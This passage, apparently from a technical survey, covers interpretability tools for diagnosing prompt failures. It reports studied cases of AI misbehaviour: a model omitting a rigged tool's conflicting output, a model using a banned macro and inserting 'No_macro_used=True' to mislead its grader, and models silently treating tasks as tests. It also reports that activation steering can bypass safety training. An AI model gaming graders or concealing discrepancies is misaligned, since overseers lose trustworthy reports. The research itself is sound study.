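where h̄ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70. An FVE of 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

Training has two stages:

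1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text that break off at random points and lists the features that a language model would most likely use to predict what follows. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the lists. The FVE reaches about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation. The reconstructor turns each into an estimate, and explanations with a smaller error earn a higher reward, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write explanations like them. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the new explanations by ordinary regression. The final FVE is 0.6 to 0.8.

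The second stage needs reinforcement learning because the verbalizer samples its words, and gradients of the reconstruction error can't pass back through sampling. A penalty also limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its earlier behaviour. Without the warm start, some early runs ended in garbled text even though their FVE rose.

The warm start also teaches the verbalizer to write in the style of Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be processing. Opus 4.5 makes these guesses without seeing any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the explanations in unknown ways, and that they did not study these biases carefully.

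An NLA gives a prompt writer a few paragraphs about any chosen token, and the writer doesn't have to think of a question first. Each explanation covers only one layer and one position, and it doesn't show which words of the prompt the information came from. Its content also depends on the layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model with a hidden motive, explanations from an NLA at a layer just before the middle described the motive, while those from an NLA two-thirds of the way through included only the habits that followed from it.

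### An English message with a Russian answer

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* summarises one case, in which a distressed user wrote at three in the morning, with their mother asleep in the next room and a glass of vodka at hand. The prompt was entirely in English, but the model replied in Russian.

The NLA explanations referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", the word that someone debugging the prompt would probably suspect first. These explanations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. When the researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

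They then counted references to languages in the explanations for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each conversation, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the NLA was mentioning languages at random.

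The references were persistent and often came before any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint signs. They searched the data and found such examples.

No word in the message was at fault, so a prompt writer who kept editing it would not have found the cause. An instruction to answer in English might have worked without removing the cause, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report trying one. Reading a model's activations can save a prompt writer effort by showing that the fault is probably not in the prompt. Here, though, the test with "champagne" needed no access to the model's internals, and only Anthropic could search the training data, so an outside user with the same explanations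 would have had a good hypothesis but no way to confirm it.

### Instructions the model represented but did not follow

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user but told the model to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

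The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that earlier result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch at that point, not that it had planned to deceive.

An attribution graph built from SAE features is consistent with the first part of the NLA's account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's output. The graph also shows a use for SAEs that the classification tests didn't cover.

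Because the tool's result did reach the model's computation, repeating in the prompt that the tool exists would probably help less than adding a rule for disagreements, such as "If your own calculation differs from the tool's result, report both." The researchers did not test such an edit. A reader of the conversation might also have thought of it, because the output already shows that the answer differs from the tool's result.

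The explanations are more informative when the output hides the problem. A training task told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. If that is right, the model had noticed and understood the ban, so stating it more clearly would be the wrong fix.

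Sometimes the fault is in the prompt. In a toy example, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model answered 42. The explanations mentioned the reward for even numbers, but the response did not. Black-box testing works just as well here, since the model always gave an odd number when the researchers removed the system prompt.

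Researchers can also use NLAs to compare two versions of a prompt. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how often Opus 4.6 treats a task as a test without mentioning it. For each response, they read explanations at 50 random tokens and looked for references to a test. They found such references on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test, and in less than 1% of ordinary use. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. After the rewrite, the share of responses with such references fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

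### False details in the explanations

NLA explanations often contain invented details, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the start of a rhyming couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot. The explanations correctly identified "rabbit" as the coming rhyme, but one also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

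Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a substantial rate of false claims about the text in the NLA's output, and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention. General claims about the theme were true most often, followed by names, then quotations and other details.

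They found several signs that a claim is true:

- It recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They compared the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that appeared at several of them were more likely to be true.
- Deleting it makes the reconstruction worse. This held on average but was too noisy to settle a single claim.
- Another method agrees with it, as the attribution graph did in the case of the rigged tool.

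A prompt writer can also check an NLA's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself. But this helps least when the writer would learn something new from a claim, which is when an NLA would be most useful. The writer can use the text to confirm that the prompt bans commas, which they already know, but not that the model read the ban as a rule about cities.

A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that such a statement is true, as Denamganaï proves. Suppose that a verbalizer wrote "full stop" for a comma and "comma" for a full stop, and that the reconstructor swapped the words back. The score would be as good as before, because it depends only on the verbalizer and reconstructor agreeing on what the words mean, but a person reading the text would be misled.

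In practice, NLAs don't seem to rely much on such private codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two open-weight NLAs, but the code did not account for either NLA's weaknesses.

A more practical problem is that a rough summary may score well. Anurin, whose work Denamganaï reviews, found that the released NLAs largely summarise the preceding text. One model's reconstructor could use explanations written for another model, with a drop in performance equal to about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If most of an activation reflects the topic and style of a text, an explanation can score well without including the detail that matters for a bug.

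Zhang and Turner tested whether training removes false claims. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on plausible explanations during the warm start, as is normal, and another on implausible ones. After reinforcement learning, the two reached FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and only 0.7% of the second's. Nobody has checked how reliable that judge was, so the percentages are uncertain. The comparison still shows that two NLAs can reconstruct activations almost equally well while one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other.

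### Independent tests

A method for reading activations should reveal something that reading the prompt does not, but many older tests don't check for this. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that popular methods could pass the usual tests without any access to the model's internals. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the knowledge stored in the model that wrote them rather than in the model under study.

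WorkspaceBench (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) tests whether activation readers can find a step that the text never states. For example, a prompt asks for the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26. Qwen3.6-27B answers "Fe", and the activation reader has to find "iron" in the activations. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) recommends the original WorkspaceBench post to anyone who wants to understand which kinds of task a lens should do well on.

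NLAs found much of this hidden content, as Denamganaï reports, but nearly every explanation also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Blank and colleagues therefore put little trust in claims that nobody can check. Token-based lenses became much more competitive when another model summarised their lists from many layers. A language model that saw only the prompt also did well, since anyone who knows chemistry can infer "iron". To show that a reader is useful for debugging, a test would need cases where the model's intermediate step is wrong and can't be guessed from the prompt, but WorkspaceBench keeps only questions that the model answers correctly more than 80% of the time.

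Denamganaï objects that an explanation with false claims can still be useful if its true claims are the ones that matter. To test this, he wrote short true statements about real conversations and up to eight false rivals for each, which differed in one or two details. A true statement might describe a story about "reality-shifting", for example, and a rival a story about time travel. A language model then had to pick the true one with the help of an NLA explanation. He measured

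gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is the share of rivals that the judge ranked below the true statement, with ties counted as half. The floor is the score when the judge gets the explanation of a different conversation. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and 1 means the judge was always right.

| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 12% | About 25% |
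| Logit lens, 30 tokens | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Activation oracle | Not available | 19% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% | 92–100% |

Explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. On that task, nearly all the methods that used the explanation or the activation had gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. So the explanations conveyed the topic but lost most of the detail. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two readers. The oracle received only the request "Describe this text" and worked at a layer it had not been trained on, and the logit lens covered a single layer.

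Prompt debugging often depends on details this small. For example, "avoid commas" and "avoid commas in the list of cities" are about the same topic but differ in one detail. If an explanation can't reliably distinguish two statements about a conversation that differ this little, it is unlikely to distinguish two similarly close readings of an instruction.

Denamganaï's second experiment comes even closer to debugging. He placed a hint before multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer, and asked whether the hint had caused the model's choice. The conversation alone doesn't show this. A linear probe on the activations could partly detect it, scoring 0.72 and 0.73 for Qwen on two sets of questions and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described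 the question and its topic. He read the activations at only one position, so explanations of activations at other positions might have mentioned the hint.

The activation therefore contained the information, but the NLA left it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar omission when Opus 4.6 wrote during a test that it suspected it was being tested. The explanations didn't mention the suspicion, even right next to that remark.

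Denamganaï ran each question again without the hint and compared the answers to find out which choices the hints had caused. A prompt writer who suspects a particular sentence can likewise remove it and compare the outputs, without reading activations.

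## Interventions: testing a diagnosis by changing the model's internals

Removing a hint from a prompt and comparing the answers shows whether the hint mattered, but not where inside the model it took effect. To find where, researchers keep the prompt the same and change the model's internals. For instance, if the comma remains after they weaken the Shakespearean style's influence, the style is less likely to have caused it. Because an intervention can count against a diagnosis, it is stronger evidence than a map of attention or attribution.

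The comma might also disappear because the change damaged the model. A convincing test therefore needs a control, such as checking that a random change of the same size leaves the comma in place.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. It needs two prompts that differ as little as possible. Suppose a model breaks the ban on commas when the prompt asks for a Shakespearean style but obeys it when the prompt asks for a journalistic one. A test along the lines that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) would go as follows:

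1. Run the journalistic prompt, followed by the words that came before the first comma in the Shakespearean response, and save the activations.
2. Run the Shakespearean prompt, followed by the same words.
3. Run the Shakespearean prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last position, with the saved one.
4. Measure how much the comma's lead over "and" has shrunk.
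5. Repeat this for every head, layer or position of interest.

The quantity measured is

effect = (Δℓ_failing − Δℓ_patched) / (Δℓ_failing − Δℓ_working)

where Δℓ is the comma's logit minus the logit of "and". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the logit difference in this way, so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour of the working prompt. If Δℓ is 2 for the failing prompt, −3 for the working one and 1 after the patch, the effect is 0.2. The comma still wins, but the patch has closed a fifth of the gap.

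Copying an activation from the working run into the failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If obeying the ban takes two heads, restoring one does nothing, but disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either head can do the job alone, restoring one is enough, but disrupting one has little effect. Models contain such backup heads, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

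A researcher can overwrite an activation with zeros, which doesn't require a second prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, supports this but warns that zeros put the model in a state outside its normal range.

The second prompt determines what the test can find. Swapping "Shakespearean" for "journalistic" reveals where the model processes the style. Tracing the comma ban would require a second prompt that changes it, for instance by permitting commas. Zhang and Nanda show how much the choice of second prompt matters, using 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". When they disrupted the landmark's name with random noise, the MLPs around layer 16 stood out. When they replaced the name with another landmark's, those MLPs barely stood out. They suspect that the noise disrupts the model's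 normal mechanisms and recommend replacing words instead.

A patch can also shrink the comma's lead over "and" by making all of the model's predictions worse. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. If "and" did not become more likely, the patch may have damaged the model rather than strengthened the ban.

Testing every combination of layer and position is slow, because each patch takes a separate run. A model with 28 layers has 1,512 combinations for a 54-token prompt and 336,000 for a 12,000-token prompt. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters, that finds important components about 100 times faster than typical patching methods. But it saves time by using attribution instead of patching, so its results still need to be confirmed with an intervention.

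For prompt debugging, the larger problem is that patching needs a prompt that already works. If that prompt does everything the writer wants, the writer can use it. Patching is more useful when the working prompt lacks something important, like the Shakespearean style. Patching could then show which part of the computation links the style to the commas, though the writer would still have to find words that separate them.

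### Tools that combine inspection with intervention

*LM-Debugger*, which Geva and colleagues released in 2022, works on the vectors stored in a model's MLPs. For each layer, it lists the highest-ranked tokens before and after the MLP, along with the ten vectors that contributed most. A user can switch any vector on or off and rerun the prompt. The tool doesn't trace attention, so it can't show how a ban in the prompt reached the position where the model generates its next token.

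In one demonstration, GPT-2 continued "My wife is working as a" with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". Geva and colleagues found two vectors that promote words such as "software" and "engineer", and switched them on. The top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

This shows that the two vectors can push the model towards software jobs, but not why it predicted "nurse". A strong enough push might override almost any cause. To test a diagnosis, a user would have to switch off the vectors that supposedly produced "nurse" and check whether the word became less likely. Strong pushes can also make the text less coherent. With vectors for positive words switched on, GPT-2 continued a restaurant review that began "Service in this place is" with "a good place to make the right efforts to make".

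OpenAI released *Transformer Debugger* in March 2024 to help users investigate small models, such as why a model wrote one token instead of another or why a head attended to a certain token. It lists the neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features that contributed, with automatically written descriptions of what activates them. Users can switch off a component and observe the effect without writing code. According to InfoQ (2024), OpenAI's Jan Leike called this a quick way to discover circuits by hand. A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behaviour. OpenAI's demonstration videos trace how GPT-2 small predicts the recipient in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to".

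A year later, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a more detailed method. It replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that people can label. It also holds the attention patterns fixed for a given prompt, as rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*. One feature's influence on another is then linear, so researchers can calculate it and draw an attribution graph from the prompt's tokens to the output. *Circuit Tracing* applies this to simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. A companion paper covers Claude 3.5 Haiku and, as Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, shows similar circuits when the same prompt appears in three languages.

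The graph describes an approximate copy of the model, so what it shows about the original is a hypothesis. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets users test that hypothesis by setting features to chosen values and watching how the output changes. If the graph shows that a feature for ornate prose raises the comma's logit, setting that feature to zero should lower the logit.

Circuit tracing has two limits that are a particular problem for the comma example. The method fixes the attention patterns, so it can't explain why a head attended to the style rather than the ban. Its graphs are also harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output, which is what a ban should do. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, lists both limits and reports that only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts such graphs,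 has since added a version that also traces attention.

| Tool | Question it answers | Models and prompts shown | Work for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LM-Debugger* | Which stored vectors promote the next word? | GPT-2, with sentence openings | Interpret lists of words and choose vectors to switch |
| *Transformer Debugger* | Why this token and not that one? | Small models such as GPT-2 small, with single sentences | Choose the tokens, follow the connections and test components |
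| *circuit-tracer* | Which features lead from the prompt to this token? | Open-weight models with trained transcoders | Read and annotate a graph, then test its features |

These methods are not suited to casual prompt writers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma, and a two-part video course on generating and analysing the graphs. Natural language autoencoders may make intervening easier, since a user can edit a description and the reconstructor can convert the edited text back into an activation.

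### Steering attention towards an instruction

Attention steering addresses the diagnosis that an instruction had too little influence. The user marks the instruction, and the software raises its share of attention while the model runs, without changing the prompt's wording.

PASTA, the method that Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, shrinks the attention weights of all unmarked tokens and rescales the total to 1:

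new weight of a marked token = a_j / C

new weight of an unmarked token = α · a_j / C

C = (total weight of marked tokens) + α × (total weight of unmarked tokens)

Here a_j is the original weight of token j, and α is 0.01 in the experiments. PASTA does this only in selected heads. To choose them, the researchers steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept the heads that ranked high on all four. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so this took about four million runs, but it only has to be done once per model.

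SpotLight, by Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, skips this search and steers every head in every layer. It sets a target share ψ_target, usually 0.1. Wherever the instruction's current share ψ is lower, it adds the following to the score of each marked token before softmax:

log(ψ_target / ψ)

If the share is already high enough, SpotLight changes nothing.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes InstABoost, a method that adds the same constant B to the attention score of each marked token in every head. This multiplies the token's weight relative to unmarked tokens by e^B.

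The three methods treat the same head very differently. The last column uses a multiplier e^B of 5.

| Instruction's share before steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 67% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 98% | 30% | 68% |

A head may give the instruction almost no attention, perhaps because it is idle and attends to the start marker instead. SpotLight raises the instruction's share of attention in such a head to about 9%, while InstABoost leaves the head nearly unchanged.

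Guardieiro and colleagues justify the constant boost with a theory that treats following instructions as a competition between rules. Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the text, and attention divides its weight among all the rules that currently apply. With m instruction rules and k competing ones, the weights are

each instruction rule: e^B / (m·e^B + k)

each competing rule: 1 / (m·e^B + k)

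Suppose the ban on commas competes with four other rules. Without a boost, each has a weight of 0.20. With a multiplier of 5, the ban has 0.56 and each of the others 0.11. To override the ban, a competing influence then has to be stronger by a factor of about

(m·e^B + k) / (m + k) = 9 / 5 = 1.8

The theory also predicts that a large boost can leave competing rules too weak to have any effect, including ones the user wants, such as the request for a Japan itinerary. When Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small model trained to apply logical rules, boosting made the instruction harder to override and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Real prompts don't always fit the theory, which assumes that an instruction pushes the model in the intended direction. In Rana's experiment, some bans made the forbidden word more likely, and boosting such a ban could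 make the word more likely still.

### Gains and side effects

PASTA produced the largest gains, but on older models. LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3 across four tasks with a plain prompt and 95.5 with steering. With steering, it averaged 85.9 on tasks that weren't used to choose which attention heads to steer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, without steering, gave an average of 73.5.

Steering made GPT-J follow the marked instruction more closely but use the rest of the text less accurately. On a task that asked for a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, steering raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the correct occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that when they steered all of LLaMA-7B's heads instead of selected ones, the model did worse on this task than with no steering.

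Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, it raised the share of prompts with every instruction met by 5 to 11 percentage points, and the average rose from 43% to 51%. Before steering, they had used a language model to separate each prompt's instructions from its task. Their unsteered Llama 3.1 8B met 55% of the instructions, whereas the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct met 75.2% in *When Thinking Fails*. Restructuring the prompts may therefore have made them harder to follow, and steering may have partly made up for that.

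SpotLight also improved answers on HotpotQA when the researchers marked the relevant facts, but someone debugging a prompt may not know which facts those are. Raising the target share too far made one model's output incoherent. In a safety test, a higher target made models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 15 tasks. The table shows the share of responses that behaved as intended.

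| Type of task | Plain instruction | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an AI persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Express an emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Answer questions | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoid toxic text | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Bypass the model's safety training | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |

Among the ordinary tasks, steering clearly beat the plain instruction only for emotions. The strong result in the last row is weak evidence about attention in particular, because a baseline called "Random", which Guardieiro and colleagues list among the methods that alter activations directly, reached 82.5% on the same task. Disrupting the model in other ways seems to weaken its safety training too.

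The main side effect was a loss of relevance. When asked to define art in a sad tone, the model under strong SpotLight steering described its own sadness and ignored the question. With InstABoost, the model kept answering the question even at a multiplier of 19, though its fluency fell from 2 to 1 on a scale of 0 to 2. Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the strength of each adjustable method on separate examples where they could measure success. Someone with a single failing prompt has no such examples and would have to try several strengths.

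### What successful steering proves

If boosting the ban removes the comma, the ban's content was available to the model, and giving it more weight was enough to change the outcome. This is evidence that the model could follow the ban, at least for that sentence. But a boost would work whether the ban had received too little attention or had received a normal amount and been outweighed by the ornate style. Steering therefore can't separate the two most commonly suspected causes, an overlooked instruction and an outweighed one.

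Because attention weights add up to 1, boosting the ban also takes attention away from everything else, including the word "Shakespearean". A good control would boost an unrelated passage of the same length. If that also removed the comma, the cause would be the reduced attention to the style, not the extra attention to the ban. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of emphasising unimportant text to future work.

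Failed steering also has several possible explanations. The model may have misread the ban, or it may be unable to write this kind of text without commas. An early layer may also have copied the ban to another token that the user didn't mark, such as the full stop after it. In one test with many types of constraint, SpotLight didn't improve compliance with constraints such as being helpful or supportive. Venkateswaran and Contractor suspect that these depend more on the model's inherent abilities. If so, stating them more forcefully in the prompt might not help either.

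### Does the same repair work in the prompt?

Zhang and colleagues come closest to comparing steering with rewording. They took the instructions for two tasks, writing JSON and replacing "he" and "she" with "they", and wrote a rephrased and a shortened version of each. The table gives average scores over both tasks and both models.

| Instruction | Without steering | With PASTA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.9 | 83.5 |
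| Shortened | 39.3 | 76.0 |
| Rephrased | 67.1 | 86.9 |

Rephrasing alone achieved a little over half the gain from steering with the original wording. Zhang and colleagues tried only one rephrased version per task, so testing more might have produced a larger gain.

The models behind this average differed widely. Rephrasing raised GPT-J's score for replacing pronouns from 39.9% to 76.0%. It also raised the share of correct occupations in the JSON task from 25.1% to 50.3%, whereas steering the original instruction had lowered it. LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 60.0% of the time with the original instruction, 57.9% with the rephrased one, and 96.6% with steering. So whether an intervention helps or hurts performance doesn't determine whether a given rewording will work.

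Steering suggested that the JSON instruction needed more weight, but the most obvious edit, emphasising it typographically, made the output worse. Putting asterisks around the instruction cut LLaMA-7B's share of valid JSON from 60.0% to 18.6%, and quotation marks cut it to 4.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such markers are too rare in the training data for a model to learn what they mean. Newer models may handle them better.

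Moving or repeating an instruction is more reliable. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested five-turn conversations with the instructions either only at the start or in every turn. Without steering, accuracy fell by about 20% over the conversation when the instructions appeared once, but by about 5% when they appeared in every turn. SpotLight also reduced the decline, and combining it with repetition helped further. On the harmful requests, placing the instructions before the user's question worked better than placing them after it, with or without steering. A prompt writer can find both edits by black-box testing.

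Steering can replace prompt debugging when the user runs the model and rewording has failed. It has to run for every response. On IFEval, SpotLight increased Llama 3.1 8B's average response time from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds. It also needs more memory, because it prevents some of the usual ways of storing and reusing earlier computations. People who use a model through a company's interface usually can't steer its attention.

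### When a correction is a repair

An intervention that fixes one failing response may break others. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied this in models that have to choose between four actions: calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly or declining. They trained a classifier to recognise from a model's activations when it was about to make a particular kind of mistake. When the classifier raised an alarm, they changed the output h of one MLP to

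h′ = h + q · s · d

where d is a direction associated with that mistake, s adjusts for the usual size of activations in that layer, and q sets the strength.

On 548 test questions, this gave Phi-3.5-mini a net gain of 55 correct decisions. Li and Li then counted what had happened to each decision:

| Before the change | After the change | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 107 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 46 |
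| Wrong | Same mistake | 47 |
| Correct | Still correct | 41 |
| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

The net gain is 107 − 52 = 55. This figure excludes the 46 mistakes that turned into other mistakes, and it doesn't show that the intervention broke more than half of the 93 correct decisions it touched. Raising the classifier's threshold didn't solve the problem.

One of their examples uses a tool that searches for flights. In all three versions of the request, the intervention makes the model ask for more information instead of calling the tool. This is right if the user didn't name a departure city. If the tool can't handle the request, the model should have declined, so the intervention replaces one mistake with another. If the user had already given all the details, the model was right to call the tool, and the intervention makes it ask an unnecessary question. A prompt edit such as "ask if anything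 is missing" could cause the same two errors, so a writer should test it on requests that already worked as well as on the failures.

Li and Li also checked whether the direction itself mattered. On Phi-3.5-mini, a random direction of the same size produced a net gain of 14, as did the reversed direction. The chosen direction gained 3 when applied in the wrong layer, and a direction for a different mistake lost 17. These controls support the diagnosis. On Mistral-7B, the controls undermined it. The chosen direction gained 12, but the reversed one gained 19 and random ones gained 29 on average. Without the controls, the gain of 12 would have looked like evidence for the diagnosis. The effect was specific to the chosen direction in five of the seven models.

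Before running the final test on three of these models, Li and Li set ten conditions for calling a correction a repair. One was that clearly more than half of the changed mistakes had to become correct. Only Qwen3-8B passed. The intervention changed 52 of its 87 mistakes, 38 of them to the correct action, and broke no correct decisions. But it acted on only 6 of the 211 correct decisions, so the risk of breaking them remains uncertain. More than half of the changed mistakes also became correct in Qwen3-4B (58%) and Gemma-2-9B (63%), but there were too few cases to rule out a true rate below half.

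Even in Qwen3-8B, correcting the mistakes may not have required changing the activations. When Li and Li instead adjusted the output scores of the four possible actions, they corrected 37 mistakes, one fewer than when they changed the activations.

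## Tests of usefulness: do internal signals lead to better prompt edits?

A writer who knows why a prompt fails should need fewer attempts to fix it. To find out whether internal signals save attempts in practice, researchers would have to compare two groups of editors, who could be people or AI agents:

1. Collect prompts that fail on some inputs, and hold back part of the inputs.
2. Assign each prompt at random either to an editor who can see internal signals or to one who can only run the prompt and read the outputs.
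3. Give both editors the same time and the same amount of computation, including whatever it takes to produce the signals.
4. Score the edited prompts on the held-back inputs, including some that the original prompt handled correctly.

The score has to include those earlier successes because an edit can break them. One suitable measure is

net repair = (failures fixed − successes broken) / inputs tested

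Suppose the original prompt produces correct answers on 60 of 100 held-out inputs. One edit fixes 25 of the 40 failures but breaks 15 successes, for a net repair of 0.10. Another fixes 20 failures and breaks 5 successes, for a net repair of 0.15. A prompt writer who tested only the 40 original failures would choose the first edit, even though the second gets more of the 100 inputs right.

A third group should get sham signals, such as a heatmap made for a different prompt, because any coloured display may lead people to reread a prompt more carefully. The test would also need nearly 400 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of edits succeed without signals and 60% succeed with them.

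No published study appears to have fully tested whether internal signals lead to better prompt edits. Tan and colleagues changed wrong predictions by masking influential tokens, but did not rewrite any prompts. Pruning with ContextCite and AT2 improved answers, but the only edit was deleting source text. The PASTA tests compared attention steering with rewording, but nobody used the steering results to choose the new wording.

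### Gradients against outputs

Automatic prompt optimisers come closer to testing this, because a program edits the prompt and the edits are compared by accuracy on a task. In GReaTer (Das, Kamoi and colleagues, 2024), the model proposes candidate tokens for one position in the prompt, then reasons through some training questions. The optimiser uses gradients to estimate how each candidate would change the error in the final answers, and keeps one that should reduce it. Das and colleagues report that GReaTer produced better prompts than text-only optimisers on reasoning tasks with small open-weight models.

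GReaTer's results are evidence that an internal signal can improve a prompt. But GReaTer also searches differently, replacing single tokens while competing methods usually have a language model rewrite whole passages, so the gradients may not account for all of the gain. It also needs training questions with known answers. It doesn't explain why the original prompt failed, so a person learns nothing from it that would help with the next prompt.

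A smaller comparison found that scoring a prompt's words by gradients had hardly any advantage over masking them. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on Llama-2-7B, which had to classify sentences as positive or negative. The gradient method calculated its scores from the five output tokens with the highest model confidence. The masking method hid one word at a time, reran the prompt and measured how much the meaning of the output changed. Dong and colleagues then replaced either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring words with random ones and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

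| Scoring method | Flips after replacing top words | Flips after replacing bottom words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 68% | 32% |
| Outputs only | 68% | 29% |

The method that used only outputs was at least as good, and it also worked on GPT-3.5, whose internals Dong and colleagues could not access. But like leave-one-out, it is slow for long prompts. Both the model and the gradient method are old, and AttnLRP might have done better.

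### Debugging from outputs alone

Black-box debugging can be much more systematic than trying one wording after another. Shbita and colleagues gained little from optimising the prompt for GraphQL queries, but their procedure worked better on other tasks. No standard test existed for one of these, turning descriptions into diagrams written in the text format Mermaid. They sorted the models' errors into categories, built a test with six criteria and added worked examples to the prompt. The overall score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 64.6 to 80.6, and that of Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct from 47.0 to 73.9.

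In another case, the main problem was the evaluation. Several models failed on the same part of a test that asked questions about documents. Shbita and colleagues compared the automatic grades with those of human experts and found unreliable reference answers and judges. After they corrected the evaluation, Granite-3.2-8B-Instruct's correctness score rose from 0.74 to 0.90. Someone who had started by examining the model's activations would have looked in the wrong place.

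These before-and-after results have no comparison group. They show that orderly testing can find the cause of a failure, but not that it is faster than guessing or using a neural debugger.

Other optimisers automate the same loop. GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), runs a prompt on examples, then gives the transcripts and feedback on errors to a language model, which suggests what went wrong and proposes new wording. GEPA keeps several prompts that each do best on some of the examples, so that it can combine their strengths. Its developers report that it outperformed another leading optimiser, and that it outperformed reinforcement learning while using far fewer runs. A neural debugger would have to lead to better prompt edits than both this automated guesswork and a person's.

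### One rewrite without a diagnosis

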